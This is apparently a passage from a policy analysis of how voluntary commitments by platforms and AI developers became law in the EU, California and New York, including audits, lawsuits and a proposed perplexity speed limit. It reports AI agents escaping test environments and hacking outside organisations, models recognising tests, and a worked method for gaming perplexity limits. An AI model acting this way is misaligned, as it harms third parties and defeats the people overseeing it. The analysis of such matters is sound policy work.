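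The Commission asked for a stronger version, and in June 2022 the signatories agreed on one with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Each company chose which measures to accept. The large platforms also promised to report every six months, with figures for each country.

According to its preamble, the 2022 text was intended to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The companies therefore knew when they signed that their promises might later gain legal weight. Most still promised a lot, perhaps partly because the change was three years away.

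The first reports, in early 2023, were patchy. According to EUbusiness, Twitter gave little specific information, while Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft provided more detail than ever before. But academics who checked all five reports found that 55 per cent of the answers to qualitative questions were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, likewise judged that the companies had only partly complied with their duty to report.

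Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, three months before the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms, so the company may have wanted to avoid promises that could soon count against it. But Elon Musk, who had bought it seven months earlier, had his own objections to content moderation and might have left anyway.

X was still bound by the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data, which the code also covers.

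### Platforms cut their promises by 31 per cent

In October 2024 the signatories asked the Commission to recognise the code. The Commission and a board of national regulators approved the request on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July (Hermanns 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). From then on, independent auditors would check every year whether the largest platforms kept their commitments. A platform that received a negative finding would have a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations.

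Signatories could still withdraw, and each platform had revised its list of promises before recognition. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares them with the 2022 lists. The organisation, a nonprofit that has itself signed the code, counted how many of 132 possible measures each of 11 services had accepted. The average fell from 77 to 53, a drop of 31 per cent.

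Adding up the services by company shows that Microsoft made almost half of the cuts:

| Company and services | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (LinkedIn, Bing, advertising) | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (Search, YouTube, advertising) | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger) | 292 | 253 | −13% |
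| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The figure of 31 per cent understates how much the platforms gave up. Many of the measures only concern running the code, such as attending its task force, maintaining its website and writing reports, and the platforms kept most of these. Excluding them, the average fell from about 45 measures to 25, a cut of 44 per cent. Measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64 per cent, those on political advertising by 55 per cent and those to help researchers by 52 per cent.

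Meanwhile, the number of signatories grew from 34 in June 2022 to 40 in January 2025. New ones are still joining, such as the French climate group QuotaClimat, which signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Judged by its number of signatories alone, the code would appear to be getting stronger.

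### Did the coming audits cause the cuts?

At least one company, LinkedIn, cited "auditing challenges" as part of the reason it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design. It argued that such terms were too vague. That is a fair objection to an audit, but LinkedIn had accepted the same terms in 2022, when no auditor was going to check its compliance.

LinkedIn's reason for withdrawing from the fact-checking measures is less convincing. It said they were out of proportion to its risks, although its own risk assessment rated election misinformation and similar dangers as "high". Google said fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube.

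Other cuts have more innocent explanations. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they do not allow it, which accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction. Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs enforcing, and that political actors in Romania had evaded TikTok's ban. All the platforms also dropped a promise to fund an independent body to vet researchers who want data, but this promise had become less necessary because the Digital Services Act has its own vetting procedure.

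American politics may also have contributed to the cuts, but it was probably not the main cause. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, and Donald Trump returned to office two days before the new lists appeared. If politics had been the main cause, one would expect Meta to have cut more than Microsoft. But Meta made the smallest cuts of the four companies and kept most of its fact-checking promises in Europe, though Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* notes that Meta warned of possible changes later.

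The approaching audits were therefore probably one important cause among several. Platforms may also have cut their promises more than they cut what they actually did. The European fact-checkers' network EFCSN complains in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before formally giving them up.

### Were the platforms keeping the promises they dropped?

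The best evidence on this comes from the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. Its assessment, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), examined eight commitments at Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok between January and June 2024, a year before the code gained legal weight.

Two reviewers independently read each service's reports and used a common grid to grade how complete and verifiable the information was. They checked the companies' claims against outside sources where they could. The observatory also asked 91 experts from 25 countries how useful the platforms' efforts had been.

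Each of the four companies received a grade for each of the eight commitments. Of these 32 grades, four were "high", 16 were "partial" and 12 were "low". TikTok did best, with two high grades and six partial ones. Microsoft received a low grade for all eight, though Botan and Meyer say this partly reflects the kinds of risk its services pose.

Microsoft therefore seems to have abandoned promises that it had hardly kept. Google's cuts are harder to explain this way. Google received high grades for cooperating with fact-checkers and for building fact-checks into its services, and then withdrew Search and YouTube from all the fact-checking measures.

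However, the grades measure how well a company documented its work, and a well-documented programme may still be weak. In its review of the second half of 2024, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) says YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking. The fact-checkers have an interest in the outcome because platforms pay some of them.

The experts' opinions are also hard to interpret. Botan and Meyer describe the platforms' efforts overall as "very limited", but their table lists Meta's support for researchers as "excellent" and Google's work in all three areas as "good". The assessment is more useful as a baseline for later audits than as a ranking of companies.

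### The first reports and audits under the law

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok published their first reports since the code's recognition. The reports cover July to December 2025 and include chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The companies still write these reports themselves, and they now report on fewer promises.

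Audits could provide a stronger check, but the record so far is mixed. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviews the 19 reports from the first year of audits under the Digital Services Act. On risks to society, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had written down its procedures and linked each risk to a countermeasure, but seldom tested whether the countermeasures worked.

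Audit results improved in the second year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) finds that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72 to 79 per cent, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The improvement may reflect better conduct, better paperwork or both. The hate speech code came under these audits, and auditors found that platforms broadly complied with it, though their results on removing content were uneven.

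A bad audit does not force a company to change. Pornhub has again refused to introduce age verification across its site, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The European Commission is responsible for acting on such findings. It can impose heavy penalties, and has fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act.

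The 2026 audits are the first that can cover the disinformation code for a substantial period. Companies had not published all of them by 1 December, so it is too early to say how well platforms keep their remaining promises.

### When companies comply early and when they withdraw

Apple is the clearest example of a company that complied early. It had kept its own connector under the voluntary agreements. In October 2022, after the European Parliament had approved the charger law, Apple's head of marketing said the company had no choice but to comply. The iPhone switched to USB-C in September 2023, 15 months before the deadline. This was deep compliance, because Apple had openly opposed the change. Carmakers also cut emissions faster once a law was on its way.

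The law would apply to Apple and the carmakers even if they withdrew their promises, and redesigning a product takes time, so it made sense to start early. Under the disinformation code, however, platforms could avoid a duty by withdrawing the promise behind it. Audits made it riskier to break a promise but hardly any riskier to withdraw one in advance, so even a platform that meant to go on working with fact-checkers had a reason to stop promising it.

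How difficult and expensive a promise is to keep also matters. In one week of January 2025, the Commission brought the hate speech code under the Digital Services Act and published the platforms' reduced promises on disinformation. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X all signed the hate speech code, but it covers only illegal content, and the platforms were already meeting its main target on average. Much disinformation, by contrast, is legal, and paying fact-checkers in every EU country is expensive.

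Some companies also make their commitments depend on what their rivals do, so one company's withdrawal can release the others. TikTok agreed to keep some of its fact-checking promises only if platforms with similar services did the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included similar conditions in parts of their safety frameworks.

The law does discourage withdrawal somewhat. A platform that refuses without a good explanation to take part in a recognised code may breach the Digital Services Act. Democracy Reporting International argues that a platform that rejects a commitment must show that its own measures work at least as well. Google says it has other tools to help users judge whether information is accurate, but it did not name them in the document in which it withdrew from fact-checking.

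## How far have AI commitments become law?

The EU and California have turned several of the AI developers' promises into legal duties, and New York will do the same on 1 January 2027. These laws require the largest developers to have a plan for severe risks and to report serious incidents. No law sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop work on a model, but the EU can order a model off its market.

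### The AI Act and its voluntary code

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to document how it built the model, tell other firms what they need to know to build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models (partly by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

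The GPAI Code turns these duties into procedures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It normally must also use outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or it cannot find qualified evaluators.

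A company can refuse to sign the Code, but the duties in the Act still apply to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, while signatories benefit from "increased trust". Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

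The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight of the 16 original Seoul signatories are on the list. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were among the first signatories.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest of the Code "overreach". Meta signed nothing. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but it has not accepted the Code's more specific rules on how to do so.

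The disinformation code let platforms choose individual measures, and they dropped many before audits began. Under the GPAI Code, a company accepts or refuses each chapter as a whole, so it cannot opt out of only the most expensive measure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models in the first year they applied. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

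The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. He describes the Commission's approach before August as "very cooperative".

The July break-in at Hugging Face was an early test for the AI Office. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

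In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Binding law has a practical advantage here over the Seoul commitments, under which nobody can demand more when a company's voluntary answer is inadequate.

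It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exempts the companies' tests. But the Act also requires developers of the largest models to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". If that duty applies despite the exemption, the Commission could regulate how companies contain models they have never sold. Otherwise, the EU's rules will barely apply to the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

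### The AI Pact and the delayed rules

The EU has meanwhile postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its simplification package, the AI Omnibus, moved the start date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The package did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

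The delay gives companies more time to show whether they will follow a law before they have to. The Commission had set up the AI Pact for this purpose, and more than 230 companies have made pledges under it. The core pledges are to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and teach staff about AI.

Companies report their own progress under the Pact, so there is no independent count of how many have kept their pledges. A company could also keep all three core pledges without changing a product. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of whether they would make an expensive change early, as Apple did when it switched to USB-C.

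### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to regulate frontier AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, 19 months after the Seoul summit. By contrast, the EU's voluntary agreements on cars and chargers took over a decade to become law.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

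- publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces the risk, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators
- follow that framework, and publish any important change within 30 days with its reasons
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk
- regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models that it uses internally.

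All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover.

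The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a model contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage, and only in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. A hack that hurts nobody might not count unless, for example, the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

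### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that barred developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act if the legislature amended it. The amendments removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

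New York's AI safety law now caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's. Large developers must publish a framework, and all frontier developers must publish reports on their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

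New York is stricter than California in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large ones must register with a permanent oversight office and help pay for it. The office is still small, and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the companies' frameworks.

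Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so the public might not learn of a serious accident from the state. This may make companies more candid with officials, but it also removes much of the reputational pressure on them. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could at least exchange confidential reports through a system that financial regulators already use.

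### Which promises became duties?

| Voluntary promise | EU (AI Act and GPAI Code) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Signatories of the safety chapter write one for the AI Office and may have to publish a summary | Yes, for large developers |
| Report on models and their risks | Yes, mostly to the AI Office and to firms that build on the model | Yes, publicly |
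| Test models for severe dangers | Yes | As the developer's own framework provides |
| Use outside evaluators | Normally, under the Code | No, but large developers must disclose how far they used them |
| Protect model weights | Yes | As the developer's own framework provides |
| Tell the government about serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Yes | Not in these laws |
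| Share information about risks with other developers | No | No |
| Halt if the risks cannot be controlled | Yes, under the Code, but the developer sets the limit | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |

The American laws mostly turn promises that companies were already keeping, such as publishing a framework, into legal requirements. The requirement to follow the framework is more important, because it gives a state a reason to compare what a company wrote with what it did.

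EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe how they would do so. In principle, a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still break the law.

### Can any law make a developer stop?

Lawmakers in California and New York considered a duty to hold back dangerous models, but both states ended up enacting a duty to publish without it. California's legislature passed a duty to hold back such models in 2024 as part of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. New York removed its version from the RAISE Act.

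Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for failing to halt only if its framework includes a promise to halt. Even then, a $1 million fine is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model.

The GPAI Code comes closest to the Seoul promise. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks and, where necessary, keep the model off the market. As at Seoul, each company defines what "acceptable" means, but it must justify its definition to the AI Office, which can challenge it and impose fines.

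The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power applies to the EU market, so the company could keep training the model, using it internally outside the EU and selling it elsewhere. The threat could still be effective, because few developers would want to lose European customers, but it depends on a small office being willing to act against a popular product.

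### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

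According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), Bonta's legal claims rely on two older laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers activities that interfere with the public's rights or safety. Bonta may have chosen these laws because SB 53 provides only for fines, while he wants a court to change how OpenAI works.

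The deception claim centers on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The complaint alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The claims of unfair practices and public nuisance concern the danger that OpenAI's testing created. They depend much less on what the company promised, so Bonta could win on them even if he loses on deception.

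The state wants an injunction, the profits from the disputed practices, and $2,500 per violation from each OpenAI entity. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per entity. The court might count differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, but the injunction would probably matter more than the penalty.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The case has just begun, and a commenter on Vinyas's post doubts that it will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction.

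Lawmakers declined to require a halt, but other plaintiffs have asked courts to order one. Some of the other states suing OpenAI want it to stop evaluating or developing new models until outsiders verify its safeguards. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, on 12 November to halt further development.

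The groups' case relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a document in which Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If such evidence persuades a court, companies will have reason to say less about the dangers as well as to promise less.

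### Did developers promise less as the laws approached?

The timing gives some support to this idea, but the evidence is weaker than for the disinformation code. Google DeepMind changed its framework to take rivals' actions into account in February 2025, and OpenAI did the same in April, months before California passed SB 53. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, though the GPAI Code was unfinished.

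Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after California's SB 53 made companies' own frameworks enforceable. The reasons Anthropic gave, mainly competition and slow governments, explain the withdrawal at least as well as legal risk does. In December 2025 it had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which probably reduced the legal risk of leaving the promise in place.

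Companies could use separate legal and voluntary documents to narrow their promises without appearing to. A company can put its obligations in the legal document and its more ambitious aims in the voluntary one. Laws against deception may still apply to the voluntary document, and the case against OpenAI will test whether they do.

An early dispute over SB 53 shows why companies benefit from wording their safety commitments carefully. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI argued that the framework required them only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy, and said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan 2026). Because vague promises are easier to defend than exact ones, a law that enforces companies' own promises gives companies a reason to write vague ones, unless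 it also sets minimum standards.

Most of the leading developers signed the GPAI Code, including its rule on unacceptable risks. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year but supported it after the governor signed it. By then the act no longer contained the ban on deployment. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of the same four companies would not promise to withhold models that had not passed independent safety tests.

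### Pressure against the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban was dropped in July, according to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had lobbied against it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' federal funding and called for a national law to override state AI laws.

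An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. As of 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems. New York opened its registration portal six days later. On 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois has its own law, which takes effect in 2027.

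Companies can also challenge these laws on constitutional grounds. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. Sokhansanj warns that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency rules, probably including the reports that SB 53 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries and did not join the suit.

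## Does evidence from Europe carry over to AI developers?

European experience is probably a good guide to how AI developers will treat promises that are easy to keep. They may keep harder promises less often than the European record suggests, because an AI developer that slows down could lose more than a carmaker or a social media platform would, and nobody can yet measure the risk that developers have promised to control. But AI commitments have few signatories, and many of the people who build the models want stronger restraint, both of which could make compliance more likely.

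### What remains without the evidence on governments

Much of the European evidence concerns governments, which answer to voters and face the same reviewers every year because they cannot easily leave the EU. An AI company answers to its owners and can drop a promise in a day. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a country to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing. Under the Seoul commitments, a company need only publish what it has changed and why.

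This difference matters less than it seems, because governments could ignore a recommendation without leaving the EU. Membership kept them in the yearly reviews but did not make them act on the advice.

If we still exclude the evidence about governments, we lose the employment strategy, the European Semester, the recovery fund and the agreement on harmful tax breaks. We keep the carmakers, the phone makers and the platforms that signed codes on hate speech and disinformation. These companies could withdraw from their commitments as easily as an AI developer can, and Twitter left the disinformation code. Like governments, they mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep and missed or avoided the harder ones, so the main pattern holds without the evidence about governments.

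The prediction becomes less certain because four cases are a small sample. The EU or campaigners also chose to monitor these cases, and promises that nobody monitored may have turned out worse.

The European companies also faced lawmakers who were fairly likely to regulate them, whereas the threat from Washington is vaguer. The White House accord of September 2026 mentions future "laws or regulations" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force. But Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks declared that they were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. The European Commission made a similar mistake when it dropped the threat of a law on phone chargers too early.

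American developers face binding rules from the EU and some states, so the European finding that companies respond to a coming law still applies to them. But a federal law is too uncertain to have much effect now.

### Did European companies face a comparable race?

Carmakers competed with one another, but the emissions agreement did not force any of them to fall behind, because each company's main rivals had made much the same promise. More efficient cars also save their owners fuel, which helps to sell them. Platforms risked even less, since removing illegal posts quickly does not give rivals a technical lead.

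Among the companies, Apple is the closest parallel to AI developers because it had a commercial advantage to protect. The tax agreement is closer still, and is the most relevant European evidence on competition, because a country that gave up a tax break alone could have lost multinationals to its neighbours. Governments gave up those tax breaks together, with the backing of state aid law.

Falling behind could do more damage to an AI developer than to any of these. AI increasingly helps with AI research, so a company with a better model may be able to build the next one faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself. A carmaker that was a year late with an efficient engine would still have customers,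 but a developer that paused just before such a burst might never catch up.

However, AI developers have a reason for caution that carmakers lacked, because they can suffer badly from their own accidents, while a carmaker bears almost none of the damage its cars do to the climate. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI faced lawsuits and an EU investigation.

OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is OpenAI's own account, and the pause followed an accident. It is less clear whether a company would pause because of a worrying test result if it had no accident to explain to the public.

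Competition gives us reason to expect AI developers to do worse on expensive promises than the European companies did, though it does not make restraint impossible. OpenAI's leaders argue that labs need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind.

### A speed limit measured in perplexity

A shared rule needs a common measure, such as the grams of CO2 per kilometre used for cars. AI risks have no agreed unit, though OpenAI proposed a substitute in late 2026.

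Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and the text has *N* pieces, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all *N* pieces )

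A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He also published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can see from them where the company stands. A week later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

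Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an "excellent research tool" but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it.

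Perplexity misses much of a model's capability because it covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant, which can add a great deal of capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph has GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit on perplexity could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

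Comparing companies is also difficult. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Even the shapes may be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the pattern in OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

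### How a developer could cheat

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would comply with any perplexity limit, because giving zero probability to a letter that occurs in ordinary text makes its perplexity infinite.

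An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a milder version might go unnoticed. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 and the rules forbid anything below 11. Its developer trains it to give one piece of text in every hundred a probability of only one in a million. The model's perplexity rises to about 11.2, which the rules allow, but it predicts the other 99 pieces as well as before.

Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors who can read a developer's training data and methods and try to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden. They warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to make changes that could affect the score, such as dividing text into pieces differently or training a model to predict several pieces at once.

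European carmakers also exploited loose rules in their laboratory tests, so gaming is not unique to AI. The more important difference is that limiting CO2 limits harm, since a gram does about the same harm whichever car emits it. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its perplexity falls from 10 to 9, and Pachocki lists the lack of connection to practical safety tests as a weakness of his proposal.

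Tests that look directly for dangerous abilities have a different problem. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that a test of an AI model can show that an ability is present but never that it is absent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested.

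Measures of AI also become outdated. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the test appeared in 2020. By 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent, close to the practical maximum, since about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. Companies then stopped reporting their scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A promise tied to such a test would have lost its meaning within five years, whereas the carmakers' target used the same unit for more than a decade.

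Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think an outsider could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for comparing companies, and that developers could improve a flawed standard once it existed. The carmakers' experience supports this view, because their exact target made ACEA's failure obvious and helped bring about a law.

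They are more worried about progress that builds up while a limit is in force. Companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them on larger models. If one company then broke the limit, or a rival obtained the methods through theft, capabilities could jump. The temptation to cheat would therefore grow over time unless the limit also covered research into training methods. Carmakers did not build up a similar stock of improvements that their agreement barred them from using.

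### Promises that may be tested only once

The carmakers' agreement failed slowly, and a law replaced it after 11 years. The extra CO2 emissions did harm, but lawmakers could still tighten the rules afterwards. If a developer breaks its promise to hold back a model that could cause a catastrophe, lawmakers may not get that chance.

The European figures are mostly averages, which are less useful for judging catastrophic risks. If platforms remove more of the illegal posts that campaigners report, users are better off even though some posts remain. With a catastrophic risk, the least careful company matters most. Suppose six developers each had a dangerous model and a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to shelve it. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would keep the promise would be only 53 per cent (0.9^6). In a race, the decisions would probably not be independent,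 because one company's release would put pressure on the others.

Most AI promises are less drastic than the promise to halt. Companies have to test models, publish reports and guard their weights repeatedly, so outsiders can spot failures and correct them, much as they did with the hate speech code. Accidents short of a catastrophe can also serve as warnings. And AI laws have followed the first promises much sooner than European laws on cars or chargers did. The objection is therefore decisive only for the promise to halt, where the European evidence is also least encouraging.

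### The case for soft law in AI

Legal scholars who defend soft law for AI see speed as its main advantage. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, argues that legislation is too slow to keep up with the technology, whereas organisations can revise a guideline quickly and involve companies and civil society in writing it. He calls soft law a "living laboratory" in which governments can try out ideas such as audits before making them compulsory. The EU's AI Act, for example, took many of its principles from an expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines.

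Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A voluntary standard is attractive because it offers a way to act early and still change course.

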